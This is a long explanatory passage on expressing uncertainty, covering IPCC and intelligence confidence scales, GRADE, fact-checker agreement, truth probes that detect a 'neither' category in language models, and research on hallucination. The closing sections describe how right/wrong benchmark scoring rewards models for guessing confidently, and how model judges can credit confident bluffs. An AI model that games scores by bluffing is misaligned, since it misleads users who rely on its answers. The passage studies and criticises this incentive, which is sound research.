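IPCC authors grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They combine these grades into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. If they give a probability for a finding, they can leave out a confidence level that is high or very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that nobody knows. Leo's 50 per cent would break this rule, so he should report limited evidence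 instead.

ODNI asks analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A minister who reads "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" in a hurry could easily remember only "high" and "attack".

The rule has not ended the confusion, according to a paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), which covers developments up to April 2019. The 2007 version of the directive required confidence levels but didn't define them, so agencies used different criteria. The paper also questions whether the two scales are separate, because the quality of the evidence affects both. It finds it plausible for an analyst to judge with moderate confidence that an invasion will probably happen, but nonsensical to call an invasion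 almost certain and claim low confidence.

Likelihood and confidence are different quantities, but a likelihood close to 0 or 100 per cent usually needs good evidence behind it. Leo can give a probability of 50 per cent with no evidence, but he would need to see some tosses to justify 97 per cent. The confidence scale is therefore most useful for probabilities in the middle.

American agencies had tried two scales long before. Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that in the 1970s the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. In a 1976 experiment, the agency used percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the source material, but it later dropped the scheme.

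### Confidence in medicine

Doctors who write treatment guidelines often use GRADE, a system that an international group of researchers began developing in 2000. It rates the certainty of evidence about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for five problems: a risk of bias, inconsistent results, evidence about patients or outcomes other than those in question, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

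A "high certainty" rating means that researchers are confident in their estimate of a treatment's effect, not that the treatment will probably help a particular patient. Suppose that large, careful trials show that a drug cuts the risk of a stroke over ten years from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. The certainty may be high, but the drug prevents only two strokes over that time for every 100 people who take it.

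GRADE also has separate ratings for the certainty of the evidence and the strength of a recommendation. A panel makes a strong or weak recommendation after weighing benefits, harms, costs and what patients want. It sometimes strongly recommends a treatment on low-certainty evidence, for instance when patients would probably die without it. This partly answers Rudner's argument that scientists can't keep values out of their verdicts, because the panel weighs the stakes openly in its recommendation. But reviewers still have to decide how much bias is enough to lower a rating of the evidence.

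### What readers think the words mean

Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, discovered by accident how differently people read probability words. In 1951 he helped write an official estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official was surprised because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

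Kent's story involves only one phrase and a handful of people, but experiments on the IPCC's terms also found a gap between what writers meant and what readers understood. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from the panel's 2007 report expressed. One sentence stated that recent temperatures in the northern hemisphere were "very likely" higher than in any other 50-year period in the last 500 years. The IPCC meant a probability above 90 per cent, but only about 5 per cent of the volunteers gave a number in that range. Their numbers were generally closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended.

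Budescu and colleagues repeated the study with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same pull towards the middle in results published in 2014. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the range next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90 per cent)". Some of the gap may come from disagreement rather than misreading, since a person who distrusts climate scientists may understand "very likely" and still answer with their own lower figure.

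If a writer means that a claim is 95 per cent likely to be true and the reader understands 70 per cent, the reader thinks the claim is six times as likely to be wrong as the writer does (30 per cent rather than 5 per cent).

Adding "I am certain" to a claim can make the speaker seem less confident, even though "certain" stands at the top of most scales. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, tested this in nine studies with 2,784 participants. In one study, Alfred says that the distance to a town is 50 miles, and Bruno says "I am certain" that the distance to another town is 50 miles. When asked who seemed more confident, 58 per cent of participants chose Alfred. A second study gave the same percentage.

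The preference for Alfred is modest and depends on the wording. When a climate scientist said "it is certain" that the sea would rise by 50 centimetres, 212 of 323 people trusted this more than a plain statement from a colleague. In the next study the scientist said "I am certain" instead, and only 124 of 299 preferred it. The same change reduced support for an expert's election forecast from 70 to 42 per cent. A speaker who says "I am certain" may remind listeners that somebody else could disagree. "It is certain" didn't always help, though, since most people still trusted Alfred more when Bruno used it.

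The word "certain" can also change how people read a number. When the sea-level example included "it is certain", 31 per cent of participants took 50 centimetres to mean "at least 50", compared with 16 per cent for the plain statement. Teigen and Juanchich also found that most people read "200 lives will be saved" as exactly 200, while "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean anything from 200 to 600. Adding "certain" for emphasis may therefore make an estimate less precise.

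These results support part of the IPCC's advice. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest sometimes stating a finding as fact, with no qualifier, when the evidence for it is overwhelming.

### Do fact-checkers agree with one another?

Two fact-checkers should usually reach the same verdict if it describes the claim and not just the person judging it. Nieminen and Sankari summarise three earlier comparisons of PolitiFact with other organisations. Michelle Amazeen found that the organisations' ratings were consistent, but Morgan Marietta and colleagues found that agreement varied by topic. Chloe Lim found that fact-checkers agreed well on obvious truths and falsehoods but less well on claims in between.

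Lim's result would be expected if the middle ratings mix different problems. Two fact-checkers may agree that unemployment fell and wages didn't, yet one chooses "Half True" because one of the two claims is right, while the other chooses "Mostly False" because wages were the minister's main point. But a scale without this defect would also show some of this pattern. A middle rating has a neighbour on each side, so a small difference in judgement can move it either way, and obvious claims are easier to judge on any scale.

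The people who labelled AVeriTeC's claims had an agreement score (kappa) of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is respectable for such work, but even trained people with clear instructions often choose different labels.

PolitiFact's chief correspondent, Louis Jacobson, told the Greek journalism organisation iMEdD in 2026 that three editors discuss each rating and usually reach a consensus without a vote. They also consider how the site rated similar claims before, which makes its ratings more consistent but can preserve an old mistake. Because the editors decide together, the procedure can't show how often they would disagree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each member write down a judgement before the discussion starts. If a fact-checker published those first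 judgements, readers could see which ratings were close calls.

### Five verdicts for a language model

Automated fact-checkers have to learn these scales from people's verdicts. In *FACT5*, Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan (2025) built a test from 150 statements that professionals had checked between January 2024 and January 2025. They chose the statements by hand, favouring those that take several steps of reasoning to check, and converted the verdicts to PolitiFact's terms, from "True" to "False". The set has 42 statements rated "False" and 27 for each of the other four verdicts. PolitiFact supplied 111 of the 150, so the test mostly measures how well a model predicts the verdicts of PolitiFact's editors.

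Chowdhury and colleagues tested two small models, Mistral 7B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken. Each model first judged the statements unaided. It then split each statement into single claims, wrote questions about each claim, searched the web, answered the questions from what it found, judged each claim and then judged the whole statement. A model could also answer "unverifiable".

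They numbered the verdicts from 1 for "False" to 5 for "True" and penalized each one by the square of its distance from the professionals' verdict. Calling a false statement "Mostly False" gives a penalty of 1, while calling it "True" gives 16. With the full procedure, the average penalty fell from 2.3 to 1.3 for Gemini and from 3.7 to 1.6 for Mistral.

A program that answered "Half True" to everything would have an average penalty of about 2.2 on these 150 statements, slightly lower than Gemini's unaided penalty and far lower than Mistral's. The comparison is rough because Chowdhury and colleagues left out statements that a model called unverifiable. Both models clearly beat this program when they used the full procedure, so the searching and splitting did help.

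Averaged over the five verdicts, Gemini gave the professionals' exact verdict only 25 per cent of the time and Mistral 27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Chowdhury and colleagues also report higher figures, 41 and 43 per cent, from running each model three times and keeping the answer closest to the correct one. A real fact-checker wouldn't know which answer was closest. Three random guesses would include the right verdict 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³), so these higher figures are no evidence of skill.

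In the same three-run results, Mistral's success depended heavily on how fine the labels were. It called 45 per cent of the false statements "False", but 93 per cent either "False" or "Mostly False". For true statements, merging the top two verdicts raised its success from 22 to 66 per cent. Merging verdicts also makes guessing easier, since three random guesses would include one of the two acceptable verdicts 78 per cent of the time. Mistral did better than that on false statements but worse on true ones.

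The model did worst on "Half True" and "True", matching the professionals on only 22 per cent of the statements in each category. It called 40 per cent of the half-true statements "Mostly True" and 33 per cent "Mostly False". Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that the "Half True" verdict is ambiguous. They could test this by labelling each half-true statement with the reason for its rating and checking whether models do better on, for example, statements with one false part than on statements that mislead by omission.

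Chowdhury and colleagues left "unverifiable" off their 1-to-5 scale because it describes a lack of evidence, not a position between true and false. Gemini labelled 49 of the 150 statements unverifiable even after searching the web. Professionals had reached a verdict on all 49, so the label mostly reflected Gemini's failure to find or work out the answer.

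## Can language models tell a false claim from one that is neither true nor false?

A language model may label a claim "unverifiable" because it has no information about the claim, or because it tends to give that label whatever the claim is. The answer alone doesn't show which, so researchers both ask models for verdicts and look for signs of a third category, neither true nor false, in the numbers a model computes before it answers. The results differ, partly because researchers have used very different sentences as examples of that category.

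### What a probe measures

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is true.

Most truth probes multiply each activation h by a weight w, add up the results and add a constant b:

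score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

If the activations are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and −1, and the constant is 0.2, the score is (3 × 0.5) + (1 × −1) + 0.2 = 0.7. A positive score might mean "true" and a negative one "false". During training, an algorithm looks for weights that put as many labelled statements as possible on the correct side of zero. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far a statement's activations lie along it.

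A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, though the model may make no use of that information.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's mean-difference probe (2024) finds its direction by subtracting the average activations of false statements from those of true ones. The resulting line runs from false to true. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that several earlier probes depend on the same assumption, that true and false are opposite ends of one line. They also criticise researchers for treating human labels as a guide to what the model has learned and, in many cases, for reading only the last token, which is often a full stop.

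A single line from false to true could in principle hold a third category in the middle. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in a claim should also have a credence of 0.5 in its negation, which makes 0.5 a natural midpoint. Experiments are needed to find out whether models represent unfamiliar statements there.

### A probe with three answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models, whose activations anyone can inspect. The models have about 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The test used 22,655 statements about which country a city is in, which disease a drug treats and what a word means. About half of the statements contain "not".

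Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used invented names for the "neither" category, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A program generated names that imitate the letter patterns of real ones, and the researchers removed any that turned out to exist. Of 500 invented city names, 219 remained after a database check and a web search.

They count a statement as "neither" for a model if what the model has learned doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. This definition concerns the model's evidence, so a claim about a real village that never appeared in the training data would also count as "neither", even though by bivalence it is either true or false.

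The probe combines three detectors, one each for "true", "false" and "neither". The claim "The city of Riga is in Latvia" only becomes true or false at the word "Latvia", so the probe has to find the tokens that matter. The "true" detector learns in three steps.

1. It starts with whole statements. It assumes that each true statement has at least one token that carries a sign of truth, and that no token in the other statements does. It then looks for a boundary that fits this assumption.
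2. It scores every token in the true statements. The highest-scoring tokens count as positive examples, provided they come from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". All other tokens count as negative.
3. It discards the first boundary and trains a new one on the individual tokens with their new labels.

The other two detectors learn in the same way. A final formula turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1, unlike the separate neutrosophic scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. If the adjusted scores z are 2 for "true", 0 for "false" and 1 for "neither", then

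probability of "true" = e² ÷ (e² + e⁰ + e¹) = 0.67,

and the other two probabilities are 0.09 and 0.24.

### Knowing when to abstain

When a probe gives a label a probability of 0.67, that label isn't necessarily correct 67 per cent of the time. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore added conformal prediction, a method for deciding which labels are plausible. They kept some labelled statements out of the probe's training and measured how badly its output fitted the correct label for each. For a new statement, they check every possible label and drop any that fits worse than the correct label did for about 90 per cent of the held-out statements.

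If exactly one label remains, the probe gives that answer, and otherwise it abstains. On average, the correct label will be among those that remain at least 90 per cent of the time, as long as the new statements come from the same mix as the ones set aside.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied the same method to the older two-way probes and counted an abstention as "neither". If these probes had found a line that represents truth, with unfamiliar statements off to one side of it or in an empty stretch in its middle, they should have abstained on statements about the invented cities. In Llama-3-8B, the mean-difference probe confidently classed most of those statements as true or false. It also gave confident scores to words such as "the" and "of" before the sentence had claimed anything. In one example, it correctly marked a statement false at the full stop, then switched to "true" at a question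 mark later in the text.

The 90 per cent guarantee did not cover the invented cities, because the two-way probes' set-aside statements were all true or false. The two-way probes were also trained on no invented names, while the three-way probe was trained on thousands. A fairer comparison is with a simpler three-way probe, trained with the same three labels but only on the last token. It did about as well as the new probe on last tokens but worse when tested on every token in a sentence. Much of the improvement over the older probes may therefore come from including a third category in training.

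### How well the probe carries over

A useful truth probe should also work on subjects it hasn't trained on. The table gives the new probe's average score over the 16 models, on a scale where 1 means every label is correct and 0 is no better than chance. The score covers all test statements, including those on which the probe would abstain.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on drugs | Tested on words |
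|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Drugs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

A probe that had only memorised facts about cities would be useless for drugs, so a score of 0.62 is evidence of something more general. The scores are somewhat inflated because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report the best-performing layer for each model. When they count only the statements the probe answers, the average on unfamiliar subjects rises from 0.63 to 0.82 for the probe trained on cities, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for the one trained on words. Judging those higher scores also requires knowing how often the probe abstains.

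Some of the probe's apparent errors may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. If a small model has never learned what a rare drug treats, a probe that labels a true statement about that drug "neither" has described the model correctly but is scored as wrong. This may be one reason scores are lower for drugs than for cities.

### Are true and false opposites inside a model?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the "true" and "false" detectors do not point in exactly opposite directions, as they would if truth and falsehood were two ends of one line. They calculated the effective rank of the two directions, which measures how many independent directions they cover. It would be 1 if both lay on the same line and 2 if they were perpendicular and equally long. It was 1.93 for the new probe and 1.73 for the simpler three-way one. They conclude that models encode true and false as related, but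 not as simple opposites.

However, the same result could arise if true and false were exact opposites and the model also recorded whether names were familiar. For example, a model might store one number for how true a statement is and another for how familiar its names are.

| Statement | Truth | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 |
| False | −1 | 1 |
| Invented names | 0 | 0 |

The "true" detector has to separate true statements from both of the other kinds. It can add truth and familiarity, which gives 2 for true statements and 0 for the rest. The "false" detector can subtract truth from familiarity, which gives 2 for false statements and 0 for the rest. Their weights, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), are perpendicular, even though true and false are exact opposites in the truth column. The finding is therefore good evidence that one line is not enough for all three categories, but weaker evidence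 about how true relates to false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the "true" direction affects what a model writes. They gave the model an unfinished statement such as "The city of Riga is in", then measured how the probability of the correct ending changed when they pushed the activations along the direction and when they pushed them the opposite way. They repeated both measurements with a random ending of the same length, because a push might make every ending more or less likely.

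Suppose pushing one way instead of the other raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 1.0 and that of the random ending by 0.3. The effect specific to the correct ending is then 0.7. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided such differences by the unexplained variation in the measurements to combine results from 48 pairs of models and data sets. With the strongest push, the effect was 0.439 for the new probe and 0.155 for the mean-difference probe, the weakest of the four they tested.

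An older probe that detects truth and negation separately scored 0.411 on steering, almost as high as the new one, although it was worse at classifying statements. A large steering effect therefore does not guarantee that a probe is accurate. The experiment also used only the directions for truth, so it did not test whether pushing along the "neither" direction would make a model more likely to express doubt.

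Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also asked the models directly whether each statement was correct, incorrect or neither. The models tended to favour one answer; Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often. Small changes in the instructions could also change a model's score considerably. A model's activations may therefore contain a third signal even if the model uses "neither" poorly in its answers.

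### When all the facts are given

A model lacks information about invented names, but the doctor's sentence "The patients improved" is hard to judge even when every result is known. Nakshbandi and colleagues tested seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on similar sentences. They wrote 100 scenarios about groups such as patients, dogs and hearts drawn on a card, and made ten test items from each. In the mixed cases, the text stated exactly how many members of the group had the property, and the correct label for both "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red" was "neither".

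The models' results on the comparison items show that they could follow the counts and the grammar. Each model labelled at least 95 per cent of the plain sentences correctly when all or none of the group had the property. In the mixed cases, the models were at least 96 per cent accurate on sentences with "all" and "not all".

But the models labelled both plain sentences "neither" in only 5 per cent of the mixed scenarios on average. The rate ranged from 0 for Mistral to 15 per cent for Gemma 2. For four of the seven models, the most common answer was that both sentences were false.

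The models chose "neither" for 40 per cent of the positive sentences, such as "The hearts were red", but for only 8 per cent of the negative ones, such as "The hearts weren't red". They called 84 per cent of the negative sentences false. Nakshbandi and colleagues suggest that models take the negative sentence to mean that none of the hearts were red, so one red heart is enough to make it false. The positive sentence may seem partly true when only some of the hearts are red.

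Like people, the models also sometimes accepted the positive sentence as true despite exceptions. They did so in 25 per cent of cases when all but one member had the property, compared with 9 per cent when about half did. They accepted 23 per cent of the positive sentences about actions and 2 per cent of those about properties such as colour.

A test with only "true" and "false" as answers would have hidden most of the difference between these models and people. The models called neither sentence true in 61 to 97 per cent of the mixed scenarios, depending on the model. Most adults in the experiment by Tieu and colleagues also rejected both sentences, so many of the models would have looked much like people on such a test.

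Whether "false" is a mistake depends partly on the theory of meaning behind the answer key. A defender of bivalence, the view that every claim is either true or false, can read the positive sentence as "all" and the negative one as "none", and call both false. Nakshbandi and colleagues found signs of this reading when they asked the model for its reasons. In 92 per cent of its explanations for calling the positive sentence false, the model restated the sentence with a word such as "all". For the negative sentence, it used a word such as "none" in 48 per cent. The test instructions mentioned "all, some, or none", which may have encouraged these restatements.

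The instructions may also have encouraged "false" answers in general, because every version told the model to act as "a strict logician". That could lead it towards textbook logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Testing the same sentences without that phrase would show how much it affects the answers.

### Can better instructions help?

Nakshbandi and colleagues tried three other prompts. In one they stated the rule about mixed groups, in another they asked the model to reason step by step, and in the third they asked it to list every member of the group before giving a verdict. The table gives averages for the seven models.

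| Prompt | Both "neither" | Highest rate for one model | Both "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 5% | 15% | 38% |
| States the rule | 11% | 56% | 53% |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | 1% | 3% | 55% |
| Asks for a list of members | 14% | 29% | 32% |

Telling the models that such sentences are neither true nor false helped one of them, Yi-1.5, whose rate of answering "neither" for both sentences rose from 1 to 56 per cent. The average for the other six fell from about 5 to 3 per cent. Given the same rule, Llama 3.1 called both sentences false in 99 per cent of scenarios, up from 54 per cent with the basic instructions.

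Listing the members raised Llama 3.1's rate from 2 to 29 per cent. However, its accuracy on groups that were all alike fell from 100 to 79 per cent, so part of the gain may have come from answering "neither" too often. DeepSeek's model did so badly on the comparison items with this prompt that Nakshbandi and colleagues excluded that run from their combined analyses. To test whether a prompt has taught a model about truth-value gaps, evaluators therefore also need to include ordinary true and false sentences.

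### Answers that change after a list of invented facts

An invented claim may affect a model's answers about real ones even when the model recognises it as invented. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, using 21 open models of about 3 to 72 billion parameters. The study covered the same three subjects as the one by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who also co-wrote this one, and added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean."

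They first asked each model whether real, true statements were true, false or neither. They then put 100 other statements in front of the question and asked again. In some runs these came from fiction, and in others they used invented names. A statement that a model first called true but no longer did after the list counted as a retraction, so

retraction rate = retracted statements ÷ statements the model first called true.

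If a model first accepts 400 true statements and abandons 200 of them after the list, its retraction rate is 50 per cent. The table shows the median rates across the 21 models for two subjects. One set of invented names imitated the letter patterns of the real statements, and the other those of the fictional ones.

| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, patterned on real statements | 51% | 49% |
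| Invented, patterned on fiction | 53% | 67% |
| From fiction | 27% | 34% |
| From fiction, only those true in the story | 17% | 29% |

Lists of invented statements changed the models' answers more than fictional statements did. Dies and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since fictional places and words are likely to have appeared in the models' training data. To check this, they measured the probability each model assigned to the key words in each kind of statement. By this measure, the words in real statements were the most familiar, followed by those in fiction and then invented names. The order of the retraction rates stayed much the same with lists of 20 or 50 statements.

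Dies and colleagues describe these changes as a loss of belief, but a simpler possibility is that after 100 sentences about places that don't exist, a model treats the next question as part of a game or a story. It may then no longer take "Surat is in India" as a claim about the real world. The combined retraction rate doesn't separate moves to "false" from moves to "neither". Invented statements often led to fewer changes from "not true" to "true" than fiction did, which looks more like a general move away from "true" than random confusion.

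In a second version of the experiment, Dies and colleagues relabelled the invented or fictional statements as "true", retrained a probe on the new labels, and checked whether it still classified the factually true statements as true. The median retraction rate, the share of those statements it no longer classified as true, stayed below 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for drugs and 8 per cent for words.

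The experiment doesn't test whether the models still encoded the correct answer while giving a different one. In the probe version, each model processed the real statement without the list of invented ones, and only the probe's training labels had changed. A direct test would place the list before the question, record the model's activations, and apply the original probe to them.

Dies and colleagues also used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to suggest what the retracted statements had in common. Rare or obscure concepts were a theme for 15 of the 21 models, and names with more than one meaning were a theme for 10. Lima, for example, is a city in Ohio as well as the capital of Peru. One of the supposedly true statements was "A violin is a string". This is true at best in the loose sense that an orchestra has "strings", so a model that stops calling it true may have improved its answer.

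### Three meanings of "neither"

The word "neither" describes a different problem in each kind of test.

| Test statement | Why it counts as "neither" | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" | The names are invented, so the model can have learned nothing about them | A reliable list of places would show that the city does not exist, though philosophers disagree about what follows |
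| "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" | The city exists only in a cartoon | The speaker could say whether the claim is about the cartoon or the real world |
| "The patients improved", when three of five did | The facts fit neither the sentence nor its negation | More exact wording, such as "all the patients" |

A model can't tell from the name alone whether Staakess, the invented city, is fictitious or just obscure. If it is obscure, the claim has a truth value that the model doesn't know. If it is fictitious, Russell would call the claim false because there is no such city, while Strawson would say that the question of truth doesn't arise. The answer "false" is therefore wrong according to the answer key, even though Russell would accept it. "I don't know of such a place" would be a better answer than any of the three labels.

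Claims about fiction are more like "January is a summer month", which can't be judged without knowing the place. "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" is a good answer in a quiz about cartoons but a poor one in a geography lesson. A model needs to recognise whether the question is about the fictional world or the real one, because if it always marks the claim "neither", it will get the quiz question wrong.

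The mixed group involves no unfamiliar names or missing context. A model could answer correctly about every invented city just by noticing odd names, but that would not help it with five ordinary patients. A model that had learned to handle mixed groups might still make up a country for Staakess.

Four chat models were in both the invented-name tests and the mixed-group tests: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The three-way probe found a signal for "neither" in the activations of models like these. However, with the basic instructions, the four models answered "neither" for both mixed-group sentences in only 0 to 15 per cent of scenarios. The two results are compatible because the probe used activations rather than answers, and the sentences were different.

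An experiment could connect invented names and mixed groups by training the "neither" detector on the names and then applying it to the groups. If the detector responded to "The patients improved" when three of five patients did, but not when all five did, that would suggest the model has some general representation of claims without a truth value. If it responded only to invented names, it would be better described as detecting unfamiliarity.

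All three studies used open models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. The 21 models in the retraction study came out between February 2024 and March 2025, so its percentages are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. Anyone with access to a newer model can ask it the mixed-group questions, but probing it also requires its activations, which companies with closed models usually don't release.

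## What is lost when an evaluation allows only right and wrong?

Suppose an evaluator asks two language models for a stranger's birthday. One invents a date and the other says it doesn't know. Most evaluations give both answers zero, so the scores don't show that only one model would have misled a user. The answer key can also hide doubt. If a person found both "yes" and "no" reasonable but had to pick one, the key records that pick as the correct answer.

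### Why guessing pays

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some of these errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate an enormous collection of text. The model would make mistakes even if every sentence in the text were true, because some facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. The number of facts that appear only once in the text helps estimate how many never appear at all. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

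Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general result, which links producing true statements to recognising them. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true statements and errors, then sorts them into true and false by the probability the model gives each one. If this misclassifies 10 per cent of the mixture, at least about 20 per cent of the statements the model produces will be errors. The result assumes that there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and that the model is roughly calibrated.

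This explains why models start out making errors, but not why later training fails to remove them. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers keep rewarding guesses through the way they score their tests. A correct answer usually earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model thinks its best guess has probability p of being correct, it can expect p points from guessing and none from abstaining. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

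Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 70 correctly, and on the other 30 their best guess has a 20 per cent chance of being right. Model A abstains on those 30 and scores 70. Model B guesses and, on average, gets 6 right, so it scores 76 and ranks higher despite making 24 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues examined the marking rules of ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Several of the other benchmarks also use a language model to mark answers, and it may occasionally mark a confident bluff as correct.

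The proof about guessing is sound, but it concerns incentives and does not show that they cause models to hallucinate. That conclusion also requires that developers train models to do well on such tests or choose which version to release by its scores. Both are plausible in an industry that advertises benchmark results, but Kalai and colleagues did not train two models under different marking rules and compare how often they hallucinated.

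### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with credence p in its answer can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t).

This is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is less than t, so answering improves the expected score only above the threshold. The table shows the expected score for three levels of credence.

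| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Credence 0.6 | Credence 0.8 | Credence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but it should be 3 (0.75 ÷ 0.25). The threshold rule is the same L ÷ G cut-off that a newsroom can use for its claims, where the loss L is the penalty and the gain G is 1 point.

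Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates usually know the penalty before they start, so they can work out when a guess is worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues want models to be told the penalty too, which most earlier model tests with penalties did not do in their instructions.

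The penalty changes how models A and B compare.

| Threshold t | Model A (abstains on 30) | Model B (guesses on 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 52 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 70 | −140 |

If the instructions don't mention the threshold, neither model is best at every level. A model that reads the threshold could guess when t is 0 and abstain at the other three levels, and so match the better score in every row.

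Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. An evaluator can test it by asking the same questions at several thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence. For example, if a model answers some questions at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75, its credence in those answers should lie between the two. If only 30 per cent of those answers are correct, the model is overconfident. If 95 per cent are correct, it abstained at 0.75 on questions it should have answered.

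"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proposes adding confidence thresholds to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests software repair, instead of creating more hallucination tests. A model that admits uncertainty would do well on the new tests, but it would still score lower than a guessing model on the existing ones, which are far more numerous.

### Who should set the threshold?

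Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does, but that harm depends on the user, as it did with Jeffrey's batch of vaccine. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tailor the penalty to every use, but suggest that even an arbitrary or random threshold allows objective marking if the instructions state it.

Even when marking is objective, the choice of threshold can decide which model wins. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right. Another gets 65 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 30. At a threshold of 0.5, both score 60. If neither model changes its behaviour with the threshold, the first leads below 0.5 and the second above it, so a company could promote its model by picking a threshold that favours it. Publishing the scores at several thresholds would make this harder and let readers use the one closest to their needs.

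Another objection is that a model may not follow the rule. Kalai and colleagues don't claim that existing models do. Even a model that tries to follow it needs accurate credences. If a model has a credence of 0.95 in answers that are right only 60 per cent of the time, it will answer at a threshold of 0.9 and lose 3 points per question on average. The penalty exposes this overconfidence, and training on the penalized score might reduce it, but stating a threshold in the instructions doesn't make the model's credences more accurate.

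A search engine can supply many of the facts a model lacks, but when a search finds nothing useful, right/wrong marking still rewards a guess. Search also may not help with mistakes of calculation. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the question.

"I don't know" is a crude way to express doubt. A model that is unsure of the exact date of an event but confident of the season could say "sometime in autumn", which is true and may be all the user needs. When a request is ambiguous, it is often best for the model to ask a clarifying question. A biography with one wrong date is better than one with ten invented events, but a rule that marks any answer containing a false statement as wrong gives both the same score. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a false trichotomy,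 though one that at least allows abstention.

The three marks work least well when a claim has no definite answer. If three of five patients improved, and a model that has all the results is asked whether "the patients improved", it could reply "I don't know" or "three did and two didn't". The second reply is better because it gives the user the full result, but a marker who requires a yes or no would give both replies 0 points.

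### Tests that count abstentions

Some newer benchmarks record abstentions separately. SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that Google researchers published in 2025, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its main score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of attempted questions it gets right, using the harmonic mean. If a model attempts a of N questions and gets c right, the score is

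F = 2c ÷ (N + a).

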